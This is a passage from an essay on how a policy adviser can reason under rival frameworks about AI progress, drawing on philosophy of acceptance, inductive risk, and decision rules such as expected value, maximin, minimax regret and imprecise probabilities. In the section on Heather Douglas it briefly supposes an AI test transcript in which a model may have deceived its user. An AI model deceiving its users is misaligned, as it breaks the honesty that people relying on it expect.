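L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes belief from acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, and nobody can just decide to have it. Acceptance is a decision to use a claim as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent, and argue from that premise, while privately suspecting that he is guilty. Unlike belief, acceptance obliges a person to accept whatever she can see follows from her premises, so the researcher can't accept two incompatible frameworks in the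 same argument. She has to accept them one at a time, much as Rescher and Manor's rules keep contradictory premises in separate groups.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, explains when it makes sense to accept one premise in one context and a different one in another. Someone planning a building project may take for granted that every contractor's bill will be at the top of its estimated range, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. If a friend offers him a bet on the final cost, he will guess lower. Similarly, someone who thinks a chair and a tall ladder are equally likely to be sound will sit on the chair without checking it but check the ladder before climbing, because being wrong about the ladder would be worse.

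The researcher could likewise accept rapid self-improvement when helping a security agency plan for emergencies, and slow diffusion when advising a hospital on what software to buy. But Bratman also requires a person's plans to be consistent with one another. If the security agency's plan depends on the hospital being ready within two years, she can't tell the hospital that it has twenty years to prepare.

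Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes an attitude scientists take that resembles acceptance, called endorsement. In one example, an entomologist called Ellie studies a moth with brightly coloured wings. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and on balance she agrees. But few people are working on the rival theory, that the moths are signalling to one another, so she takes it up, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it. Fleisher considers her endorsement rational because a field learns more if somebody develops its unlikely theories.

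Endorsement isn't a good enough basis for advising the committee, though. Fleisher confines it to a research field, and thinks that policymakers should normally defer to experts' judgement. They can't do that if the experts are defending theories they privately consider improbable. The researcher may defend the theory of rapid self-improvement at a conference for the good of the debate, but if she does the same before the committee, she misleads it.

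### Is acceptance belief under another name?

Accepting a premise is different from believing it, though the critic may suspect they are the same. Bratman's builder plans as if the bills will come in at the top of the range. If he believed they would, he would bet on it, but he doesn't. His behaviour isn't confused, so he is planning with a premise he doesn't believe.

In *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True*, Pascal Engel agrees that the two attitudes differ but argues that acceptance rests on belief and is therefore a species of it. Acceptance does seem to rest on belief. The builder accepts the high figure because he believes that such costs are possible and that a shortfall would hurt more than a surplus. Without those beliefs his acceptance would be arbitrary, but he can hold them without believing the figure itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*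 notes that philosophers define acceptance in radically different ways and dispute whether it can serve all the purposes they give it. The researcher needs it only for a limited purpose. If she accepts rapid self-improvement for the purposes of the bill, she must believe that it is likely enough, and that the possible mistakes differ enough in the harm they would do, to justify planning for it.

The critic is partly right. Acting on a framework requires at least some supporting beliefs, and an adviser who can't state them is guessing.

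### Choices that cannot wait

The researcher might prefer to say nothing until the evidence improves. W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) is usually cited in support of waiting. Clifford argues that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He describes a shipowner who talks himself into thinking that an old emigrant ship is sound, sends it to sea, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford finds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence before him.

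William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that some choices don't leave room for this much caution. He calls a choice genuine if it is live, forced and momentous:

- In a live choice, both alternatives seem possible to the person choosing.
- A forced choice leaves no way to avoid choosing. James's counterexample is whether to go out with or without an umbrella, since one can stay at home.
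- A momentous choice is a unique opportunity with a lot at stake, and the person can't take it back later.

James argues that if evidence can't settle a genuine choice, people may let their hopes and fears settle it. He adds that leaving the question open is also a decision and carries the same risk of missing the truth.

Clifford and James disagree less about action than about belief. Clifford says that people often have a duty to act on probabilities that don't justify belief, because acting and watching the results is how they get better evidence. He adds that someone who already holds a strong belief can't investigate the question fairly, which is a good reason for an adviser to accept a framework without believing it. James defends belief because his subject is religious faith, and he thinks part of its benefit comes from believing, but the committee doesn't need the researcher to believe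 the framework.

James's argument also applies poorly to legislation. He claims the right to choose his own form of risk when his own stake is important enough. A bill on AI puts everyone at risk, including people with different hopes and fears, and in that respect the adviser is closer to the shipowner.

James does offer her an answer to the critic. He gives "Either call my theory true or call it false" as an example of an avoidable choice, because one can decline to judge the theory. The vote forces the committee to decide about the bill without forcing anyone to declare which framework is true. The original objection treats these as the same choice.

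However, nearly any choice can be made to look forced. According to a Princeton course page on *The Will to Believe*, "do X now or don't do X now" is always forced, since declining means not doing X. It is more useful to ask what would be lost by waiting. A researcher choosing a project usually loses little. James mentions a chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis and, if the results are inconclusive, has lost only the year. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights can wait and still publish later, but it can't undo publication. The committee can't wait in this sense, because a delay has much the same effect as a no vote. A yes vote is easier to reverse in principle, but by the time the legislature considers repeal, the licensed firms may be rich enough to prevent it.

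In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the pragmatist John Dewey argued that governments should treat all their policies as working hypotheses, which people test by carrying them out, observing the consequences closely and revising them. On this view, an adviser doesn't have to believe a hypothesis before testing it, just as a chemist doesn't. But an experiment requires somebody to record the results and somebody able to stop it. A licensing scheme could meet both conditions if the law provided for them, whereas nobody can stop the unrestricted publication of weights once it has happened. Dewey's approach therefore gives the researcher a modest reason to prefer the bill, provided that she trusts the legislature to revise it.

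### How sure is sure enough?

The researcher still needs to know how likely rapid self-improvement must be before she recommends acting on it. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence alone can't answer this. No evidence proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

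A short calculation makes the argument exact. Let p be the probability that rapid self-improvement is coming. If the legislature passes the bill and it isn't, that is a false alarm. If the legislature rejects the bill and it is, that is a miss. Measure the cost of each mistake against what the better choice would have achieved in the same circumstances. Then

expected cost of passing the bill = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm,

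expected cost of rejecting it = p × cost of a miss.

Passing the bill is better when the first quantity is smaller than the second. They are equal at the threshold

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, the threshold for supporting the bill is a probability of 1/10. A researcher who gives rapid self-improvement a probability of 0.2 thinks it is probably false, with odds of four to one against it. She should still support the bill, because passing it has an expected harm of 0.8 and rejecting it has an expected harm of 1.8.

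The same formula explains Bratman's chair and ladder. Suppose a check reveals any defect at a loss of 1 unit, a collapsing chair does 10 units of harm, a collapsing ladder does 1,000, and each has a 1% chance of being defective. The net loss from missing a defect is the harm minus the 1 unit saved by not checking, so the threshold for checking is 1/10 for the chair and 1/1,000 for the ladder. Since 1% is below the first threshold and above the second, someone can consistently check the ladder but not the chair while thinking both equally likely to be defective.

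It also shows that the critic can learn little about the researcher's beliefs from her advice. With these costs, if she says yes, the critic can infer only that her p is above 0.1, so it could be 0.11 or 0.99.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that Rudner had misdescribed the scientist's job. The same hypothesis matters to many decisions, which can require different levels of confidence. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, so no single threshold is right for "accepting" that it is free of live virus. As *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003) summarises his view, scientists should favour no theory and should supply probabilities that other people can use in their own decisions, so the researcher would only report the probability of 0.2 to the committee.

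Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that to report a probability of 0.2 is to accept the hypothesis that 0.2 is the right figure, and someone must decide that the evidence for it is good enough. This reply isn't decisive, since a person can have a degree of belief without first accepting a claim about it. But Katie Steele, in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), concedes that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument and defends his conclusion for people who advise governments. Advisers have to communicate their results in some form, and public decisions differ from private ones. An adviser who must describe a probability of 0.2 as either "unlikely" or "possible" knows that the choice of word will affect the vote.

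Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, belongs to the same tradition, and her best-known case shows values entering research even earlier. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling the many borderline slides malignant risks overregulation, while calling them benign risks people's health, so the consequences of error matter to how the data are recorded, before anyone calculates a probability. Tests of AI systems also produce borderline cases, such as a transcript in which a model either deceived its user or made a clumsy mistake. Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but are never evidence themselves.

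### When the frameworks disagree about the costs

The calculation gave a definite answer because it started with losses of 1 and 9. The inspector of drugs and belt buckles can choose such numbers because everyone agrees that poisoning is worse than a broken buckle. The researcher can't get an agreed pair of numbers from the two frameworks.

One obstacle is that the frameworks measure harm in different units. Suppose the researcher takes the harm of a miss from the rapid self-improvement framework, measured in lives, and the harm of a false alarm from the slow diffusion framework, measured in lost freedom and weaker defences. If she treats one unit of each as equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If she treats a unit of false-alarm harm as ten times as bad as a unit of harm from a miss, the threshold is 10/(10 + 9), or about 0.53. Her probability of 0.2 is above the first threshold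 and below the second, so her advice changes with how she weighs the units, even if she has learned nothing new about AI.

The frameworks also disagree about what the bill would do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions delay access to a capability by a few months at most. If they are right, rejecting the bill does little harm even if dangerous systems are on the way, because the bill would barely have slowed them down. If the loss from a miss is 0.5 instead of 9, the threshold rises to 0.67. A framework includes beliefs about which measures work, so she can't avoid the dispute by treating each framework as a description of a different possible world.

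Very large harms cause a different problem. If a miss is a million times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of about one in a million, and the framework that predicts the greatest disaster determines the decision almost regardless of the evidence. James identified this problem in Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God at any odds. James says anyone could write a letter promising infinite happiness to those who believe in him, and the logic would be as good as Pascal's. He avoids this conclusion because the letter-writer's claim isn't live for his audience, meaning that they don't see it as a real possibility. But he defines liveness relative to a person, and different members of a committee will find different disasters live.

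The formula still has a use here if she turns it round. Passing the bill is better when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − p) / p.

At p = 0.2 the right-hand side is 4. She can tell the committee that she would support the bill if wrongly rejecting it is more than four times as bad as wrongly passing it, and oppose it otherwise. This is more useful than a probability alone, and it lets people voters can remove from office decide how to weigh lives against freedom. The committee's members may well disagree about the ratio, but they can debate it without first settling what intelligence is.

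### Frameworks that change what they describe

The calculation also assumes that p stays the same whatever the legislature does. That is reasonable for theories of nature. Astronomers' arguments about Ptolemy and Copernicus did not change how the planets moved. A framework for designing something is different, because people use it to decide what to build. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), for example, describes advanced AI as a collection of separate services instead of a single agent with its own goals. If enough engineers adopt that picture, they will build services, and the picture will become more accurate.

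Using a model can move the world closer to it, within limits. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie documents a case from finance in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). Economists published the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options in 1973, and early prices on the Chicago exchange often differed from it. Then traders began carrying sheets of prices calculated from the formula, buying options that looked cheap and selling those that looked expensive, and market prices moved closer to the formula. Trading also became cheaper in those years, which would have improved the fit anyway, so the traders' use of the sheets may not explain the whole change. After the crash of 1987, prices moved away from the formula again.

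For AI, the worrying example is a race. Imagine a government that gives rapid self-improvement a probability of 0.2 and considers a crash programme to get there before its rivals. It uses the same costs as before, 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss. Let L be the harm that rapid self-improvement does even to a country that has prepared for it. If the programme doesn't affect the probability,

expected cost of the programme = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × L,

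expected cost of no programme = 0.2 × (L + 9) = 1.8 + 0.2 × L.

L appears equally in both lines and cancels out, which is why the threshold formula could omit it. The programme looks worthwhile. But if rivals see the programme and start their own, raising the probability to 0.3, its expected cost becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × L, and it is the worse choice whenever L is greater than 11. A government therefore has the strongest reason to avoid making rapid self-improvement more likely if it considers the outcome terrible even for the well prepared. The researcher should check the licensing bill for the same effect, since it might slow the race by restricting who can train the largest models, or speed it up by concentrating money and talent in a few firms.

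Self-fulfilling expectations can also help. James describes how a few robbers can plunder a train full of passengers because each passenger expects no one else to resist. If they all expected the others to resist, they would all do so, and nobody would try to rob trains. An agreement between governments to slow AI development is similar, because each government will keep to it only if it expects the others to. James's argument that we may believe ahead of the evidence is most persuasive in such cases, although a passenger who resists will be shot if the others don't join in.

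These effects also make the results of Dewey's test harder to interpret. If a government launches its crash programme and AI then improves very fast, officials will have learned what happens when a government acts on the framework, but not what would have happened if it hadn't. They will still be tempted to conclude from the fast progress that they were right.

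## Which rules turn several frameworks into one choice?

The licensing bill gave the committee only two choices, so the researcher could reduce her advice to one threshold. Committees often have more options. Suppose this one now asks her to compare three policies: halting the training of the most capable models, passing only light rules, or monitoring developers closely while preparing a halt that the government could order at short notice. She scores how well each policy would do if AI advances explosively and if it spreads slowly. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

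| Policy | Score if AI advances explosively | Score if AI spreads slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 80 | 20 |
| Monitor and prepare a halt | 65 | 70 |
| Light rules | 0 | 90 |

Someone certain of explosive progress would recommend the halt, and someone certain of slow diffusion would recommend light rules, so nobody who relied on a single framework would recommend monitoring. We assume for now that both frameworks measure value on the same scale, that one of them is right, and that the policy doesn't affect which one is right.

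### Expected value

Let p be the probability that AI advances explosively. The expected values are

halt: 80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p,

monitoring: 65p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 5p,

light rules: 0p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 90p.

Monitoring comes out best for every p between about 0.24 and 0.77, so the researcher needs only a rough idea of p to make a firm choice. For example, a colleague who puts the odds at two to one in favour of explosive progress and another who puts them at two to one against should both recommend monitoring.

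This is a counterexample to the claim that every action presupposes one framework. She recommends monitoring because she takes both frameworks seriously, and she would stop recommending it if she became certain of either. Expected value is a rule for choosing and makes no claim about what AI will do, so even if the critic calls it a further framework, it can't contradict either view of AI.

The result depends on the scores, above all on the score of 65 for monitoring if AI advances explosively. That score assumes the monitors would notice the danger in time and the government would act on their warning. If she lowered it to 40, monitoring would be best only for p between about 0.33 and 0.56. With a score below about 23, monitoring wouldn't be best for any p. She may learn more by asking how much warning people would get than by trying to refine p.

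### Rules without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has grounds for a probability of AI catastrophe. Someone who agrees with them can use maximin, which selects the option with the highest worst score. The worst scores are 20 for the halt, 65 for monitoring and 0 for light rules, so maximin selects monitoring.

Another rule, minimax regret, dates from work by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) sets out the steps. The researcher subtracts each score from the best score in its column to get the regret, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

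| Policy | Regret if explosive | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Monitor and prepare a halt | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Light rules | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Minimax regret also selects monitoring, but the two rules can select different policies. Suppose explosive progress would do 100 points of damage whatever the legislature did. The scores in that column fall to −20, −35 and −100, and maximin now selects the halt. Compared with monitoring, the halt gains 15 points if AI advances explosively and loses 50 if it spreads slowly, but maximin compares only the worst scores, so the 50-point loss doesn't count. Minimax regret still selects monitoring, because regret is the difference between scores in the same column and subtracting 100 from all of them leaves it unchanged.

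*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives an example from energy planning, a future in which British homes burn hydrogen. The pipes and plant for hydrogen would cost a lot however many power stations the country built, so a planner who looked only at worst total costs might choose power stations to suit that one future. Cai (2025) makes a similar judgement about climate policy in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, where maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret less so.

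The word "regret" can mislead. Bonanno points out that people often never learn what would have happened if they had acted differently, and he proposes counting regret only when they know they could have done better. If a halt prevents anyone from finding out whether AI would have advanced explosively, nobody can know that another policy would have been better. The halt then carries no regret under Bonanno's definition, so a rule that minimizes regret would choose it. Politicians may feel this way, but it is a bad reason for a halt. The researcher should count the value a policy loses, whether or not anyone finds out about the loss.

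Maximin and minimax regret also depend heavily on which frameworks she puts in the table. Suppose a colleague insists on a third column, in which the monitoring agency becomes a tyranny. Monitoring scores −100 there, and the other two policies score 10. Both rules now select the halt, however far-fetched that scenario is. Anderson and Zachary warn that a planner who avoids arbitrary probabilities this way may end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

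To remedy this, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give each possibility a weight from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible) and multiply its regrets by that weight. The weights don't have to add up to one, so giving more weight to one framework doesn't mean giving less to another. If the tyranny column gets a weight of 0.1 and the others keep a weight of 1, monitoring's regret there falls from 110 to 11, and monitoring wins again. But somebody still has to choose the 0.1. If the halt and light rules are the only options and the original two columns are the only possibilities, weighted regret gives the same answer as expected value with probabilities in the same ratio as the weights.

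### A range of probabilities

The researcher may think that p is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 without being able to say more. She then has imprecise probabilities, a set of numbers in place of a single one. Philosophers and statisticians have two main tests for what she may choose:

- An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected value for at least one p in the range.
- An option is maximal if no single rival has a higher expected value for every p in the range.

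Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that both tests agree with expected value when the range shrinks to one number. For p from 0.3 to 0.7, only monitoring passes either test. For p from 0.1 to 0.9, all three policies pass both, since light rules are best at 0.1, monitoring at 0.5 and the halt at 0.9. The tests then don't help her choose. Some philosophers think our ignorance about the distant future is so deep that nearly every choice is like this.

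The tests give different results when the middle option is poor. Suppose monitoring is replaced by a weak licence full of exemptions, which scores 45 under either framework, and p ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The halt beats the licence only when p is above about 0.42, and light rules beat it only when p is below 0.5. Neither beats it at every value of p, so the licence is maximal. But for each value of p, at least one of them beats it, so it isn't E-admissible. Maximin and minimax regret both still select it, so they can recommend a policy that isn't best at any value of p.

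Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives a reason to prefer the stricter test. In his example, as in this one, choosing at random between two other options beats the compromise. If the legislature chose the halt with 60% probability and light rules with 40%, the expected score would be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0 = 48 if AI advances explosively and 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 90 = 48 if it spreads slowly. Both are higher than the compromise's score of 45.

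No legislature would settle the matter by lottery, and one that strongly wants to avoid extreme outcomes could still defend the weak licence as insurance. But the lottery is a useful test, because a policy halfway between two camps can be worse than picking a camp at random. Monitoring easily beats the lottery under both frameworks, by 65 to 48 under one and 70 to 48 under the other.

### With only two options

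Now take the middle option away, so that the committee must choose between the halt and light rules. The halt has the higher expected value when

20 + 60p > 90 − 90p,

that is, when p is above about 0.47. The threshold formula for the licensing bill gives the same number, because a false alarm costs 70, a miss costs 80, and 70/(70 + 80) is about 0.47. The two colleagues who agreed on monitoring now give opposite advice. If the researcher's range is 0.3 to 0.7, both policies are E-admissible and both are maximal, so she has no recommendation to make.

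The critic's objection is therefore strong when there are few options, but it is not quite right. An adviser can favour the halt at p = 0.48 without believing that AI will advance explosively. To choose between the two policies, though, she needs either a fairly exact p or a rule that works without one. In this position, she may do more good by drafting a third option than by refining her estimate.

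Maximin and minimax regret both select the halt. Its worst score is 20, against 0 for light rules, and its largest regret is 70, against 80. But minimax regret has a defect that theorists have known about since Savage's time. Suppose an industry group proposes subsidising AI and abolishing the existing rules. This scheme scores −50 if AI advances explosively and 110 if AI spreads slowly. The best score in the slow column rises from 90 to 110, which adds 20 to the regret of every existing option in that column.

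| Policy | Regret if explosive | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Light rules | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Subsidise and deregulate | 130 | 0 | 130 |

Minimax regret now selects light rules, even though nothing about the halt or light rules has changed and the new scheme came last. Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also notes. If monitoring were available, minimax regret would still select it after the new scheme was added, with a largest regret of 40. But adding a proposal scored at −50 and 160 would raise monitoring's largest regret to 90 and leave light rules at 80, so monitoring would no longer be selected.

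Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable losing option can make any option win under minimax regret, provided that option is the single best one in at least one scenario. They worry about this in practice because Britain's National Grid has used the rule to decide each year which network projects to start, and firms that want a project approved could try to game it. They also prove that, with three or more options, a regret-based rule can avoid this defect only if it gives the same answers as expected value with some set of probabilities.

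Someone might defend the switch on the grounds that, if the subsidy scheme really could achieve 110, the halt gives up more than anyone had realised. That defence depends on the score of 110, which may have come from the person who proposed the scheme. Anderson and Zachary mention a weaker condition that minimax regret does satisfy: a new option can't change the choice between the old ones unless it beats all of them in some scenario. The researcher therefore knows to examine closely any late proposal whose scores meet that condition.

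### What the average leaves out

The expected values depended on the assumption that exactly one of two frameworks is right. But the frameworks divide up the possibilities differently. Gradual disempowerment could happen whether AI advances explosively or spreads slowly, so it splits each of those columns in two. The table therefore needs four columns: explosive with disempowerment, explosive without it, slow with disempowerment, and slow without it.

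She might define the columns by something observable, such as whether AI systems do most AI research by 2030. Both camps can understand that question, but she still won't know what to write in the column. If AI systems were doing most AI research, Kokotajlo would expect very fast progress to follow, and Narayanan and Kapoor would not. So she has to split the column again, by framework, before she can score light rules.

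Both frameworks could also be wrong. Dominitz and Manski describe a case from economics. To explain why the US Federal Reserve was slow to fight inflation in the 1970s, Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent represented it as averaging over three models of the economy, starting from the end of 1959. They gave two of the models a starting probability of 0.01 each, but a real official in 1959 could not have done so because economists hadn't invented those two yet. An AI researcher today may also be missing frameworks that no one has invented yet.

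Dominitz and Manski handle this case by adding a leftover possibility, "none of the above", and setting limits on how good or bad each option could be in that case. Suppose the researcher can say only that each of her three policies would then score between −100 and 100. Each could fall short of another by as much as 200, so at full weight all three have the same largest regret and minimax regret can't separate them. At a weight of 0.1, the 200 becomes 20. The largest regrets return to 70, 20 and 80, and monitoring has the smallest. She can therefore allow for being entirely wrong and still choose, provided she is willing to give that possibility limited weight or set narrower limits on the scores.

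### When the frameworks value different things

The scores so far have shared a scale, but with the licensing bill, one framework counted lives and the other freedom. Let one point on the slow-diffusion scale be worth k points on the explosive scale. At p = 0.5, monitoring has the highest expected value for any k between 0.3 and 3.25. Light rules do best above that range, and the halt does best below it. The researcher can therefore be wrong about the exchange rate by a factor of three in either direction without changing her advice. An error of a factor of a million would change it, and differences that large can arise if one framework counts all future lives. Minimax regret also needs the exchange rate, because it compares the 70 with the 80.

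A disagreement about values can sometimes be handled like a disagreement about facts. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) pairs six climate models with seven discount rates, which set how much less a benefit counts the later it comes. It then looks for the climate policy with the smallest maximum regret across all 42 pairs. This is possible because every discount rate enters the same formula, but nobody has a formula for weighing lives against freedom that is accepted both by people who put lives first and by people who put freedom first.

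Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed several rules for choosing an option when theories value different things. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend one of them, maximising expected choiceworthiness, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The rule applies expected value to moral theories. The researcher scores each option under each theory, weights the scores by how likely she thinks each theory is, and picks the option with the highest total.

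Where two theories have no common scale, she has to construct one. Ted Lockhart suggested in 2000 that every theory's best option should count the same, and likewise its worst. If she stretches each column to run from 0 to 100, monitoring scores about 81 and 71, and it wins for p between about 0.26 and 0.79. This method treats the stakes as equal across frameworks, even if little is at stake in one of them. It also shares a defect with minimax regret, since adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. With only the halt and light rules available, the halt scores higher at p = 0.52. Adding the subsidy scheme changes how the columns are stretched, and light rules win.

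She could avoid comparisons between theories by acting on the one she finds most likely. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of this rule, known as "my favourite theory", in 2014. Under it, she would choose the halt at p = 0.51 and light rules at p = 0.49. She would never choose monitoring, although it is far better on average at both values. The rule also depends on how she counts theories. If explosive progress has a probability of 0.4 and slow diffusion 0.6, slow diffusion is her favourite. If she then splits slow diffusion into two versions with 0.3 each, explosive progress becomes her favourite. This rule is the worst of the three, and it is the one that fits the critic's picture of commitment.

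A third proposal, by Nick Bostrom and Ord, is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt developed the idea using the mathematics of bargaining. In its simplest form, with equal numbers of delegates, the parliament picks the option with the largest product of gains over what each side would get if talks failed. Suppose each side would get its worst score, 0 for explosive progress and 20 for slow diffusion. Then

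halt: (80 − 0) × (20 − 20) = 0,

monitoring: (65 − 0) × (70 − 20) = 3,250,

light rules: (0 − 0) × (90 − 20) = 0.

Monitoring wins. Multiplying either side's scores by a thousand doesn't change the ranking, so the researcher needs no exchange rate between the two sets of scores, but she does need to know what happens if talks fail. If light rules stay in force by default, the slow-diffusion delegates already have their 90 and will refuse monitoring unless they get something in return. The parliament then gives the status quo the same advantage it had when advisers abstained.

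Averaging can also go wrong in a way that has nothing to do with scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* reports a theorem about groups whose members differ in both probabilities and values. No single compromise probability and value scale, other than one that a member already holds, can be relied on to respect the preferences that all the members share. A small example shows why:

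- Adviser A is 90% sure of explosive progress. She thinks a measure would do 10 points of good in that case and 20 points of harm otherwise. She expects a gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Adviser B is 90% sure of slow diffusion. He thinks the measure would do 10 points of good in that case and 20 points of harm otherwise. He also expects a gain of 7.

If the group averages the advisers' probabilities and values separately, it gets a probability of 0.5 and a value of −5 in both cases, so it expects a loss of 5 from a measure that both advisers want. The same can happen to one person who averages the parts of two frameworks she holds. She should work out what each framework as a whole recommends before she combines anything. The advisers' agreement may still be fragile, since each supports the measure for a reason the other thinks is mistaken.

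### Elga's bets and the money pump

A pluralist who leaves her probabilities imprecise faces a different objection, about what happens over several decisions. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one straight after the other, on a claim H:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

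Taking both bet A and bet B guarantees a gain of $5, so it is foolish to refuse both. Nobody with a precise probability for H would do so, because bet A has a positive expected value when that probability is below 0.6, bet B does when it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions. But if a researcher's probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 and she considers each bet by itself, E-admissibility permits her to refuse A and then B.

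A legislature could easily miss a certain gain by judging measures one at a time. Suppose that in January it considers a measure that would do 15 points of good if AI spreads slowly and 10 points of harm if it advances explosively. In February it considers one with the scores reversed. It finds no clear case for either and rejects both, although passing both would have done a net 5 points of good in either scenario.

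A money pump goes further and leaves the victim worse off than before. Suppose the researcher's p ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and monitoring isn't available. A government with a halt in force may replace it with light rules, since neither is better throughout the range. Later it may replace the light rules with a new halt, which scores 75 and 15 because setting it up again loses 5 points under each framework. That swap is also permissible, because light rules are better than the new halt at some values of p in the range and worse at others. The government then has a policy that is worse than its original one under both frameworks, even though its rule permitted each swap.

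Elga rejects several ways out. The bettor could act as if her probability were the midpoint of the range, 0.45. She must then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and if such precision is acceptable in her bets, she has little reason to object to it in her beliefs. She could narrow her range whenever she acts, so that refusing bet A commits her to thinking H likely. That would be like becoming more confident of rain because she had put on a raincoat. Or she could plan to take bet B if she refuses bet A. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money has no reason to keep such a plan, because bet B's payoffs are the same whether or not she was offered bet A.

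In Elga (2012), *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, he conceded that one rule escapes his argument. It selects the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Someone who follows it and thinks ahead will reason like this:

1. If she has taken bet A, then taking B guarantees $5, while refusing B leaves an expected value as low as −$5. She will take B.
2. If she has refused bet A, then taking B has an expected value as low as −$7.50, while refusing B gives 0. She will refuse B.
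3. Taking A therefore leads to a gain of $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she takes A.

Elga points out that the rule has a serious drawback, because it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. That is awkward for AI policy, where much of the value of monitoring lies in what the monitors find out.

Other philosophers reject the argument itself. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, objects that Elga evaluates each bet as if the person betting couldn't foresee her own next choice, although she has been told which bets are coming. Chandler admits that the most permissive rules still face problems after this correction. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even a sound argument of this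 kind would show only that people lack a good decision rule for imprecise beliefs, not that the beliefs are mistaken. The researcher would still need such a rule.

Her situation is easier than that of Elga's bettor in one respect. Elga's objection to plans assumes a person who loses nothing by breaking them, but when a government breaks a plan, companies that relied on it lose money, other countries trust the government less, and officials have to start again. The government therefore has ordinary reasons to keep to a plan, and it also has a written record of what it has turned down. The committee can avoid Elga's trap by considering the January and February measures together, and it can avoid the money pump by refusing any policy that is worse under every framework than one it has just given up.

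## How do planners test a policy against many incompatible models?

An adviser to a real legislature has to choose which policies to compare, such as a halt, monitoring and light rules, and which possibilities to test them against. She then has to work out how well each policy would do, rather than invent the scores. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, observes that decision theorists give little guidance on this work because their rules assume it is already done. Policy analysts have studied it more closely. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed a method called Robust Decision Making around 2000, and RAND now uses it in water, energy and coastal planning.

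The method is attractive to a pluralist because it lets a researcher test one policy in models that contradict each other without first deciding which is right.

### Starting from the policy instead of the forecast

Planners have usually made a forecast first and then chosen a policy to suit it. A city's water planners, for example, would ask climate scientists how likely various amounts of rain and heat are, then draw up options for the most likely conditions. Helgeson points out that detailed regional forecasts are expensive and very uncertain. If a forecast is overconfident, planners will consider too narrow a range of options.

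Planners can instead start with a policy and a standard it has to meet, and ask what would make it fail. Helgeson describes a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs in which the standard was a 95% chance of meeting demand in any given year. The analysts worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the existing reservoirs miss that standard. Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely the city was to face such conditions, which is much easier than forecasting the whole climate.

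Robust Decision Making applies this idea to many uncertainties at once:

1. The analysts and the people they advise list their goals and some candidate policies.
2. They build one or more computer models that calculate how a policy turns out under given assumptions.
3. They run each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
4. They search the results for the conditions under which a promising policy fails, a step called scenario discovery.
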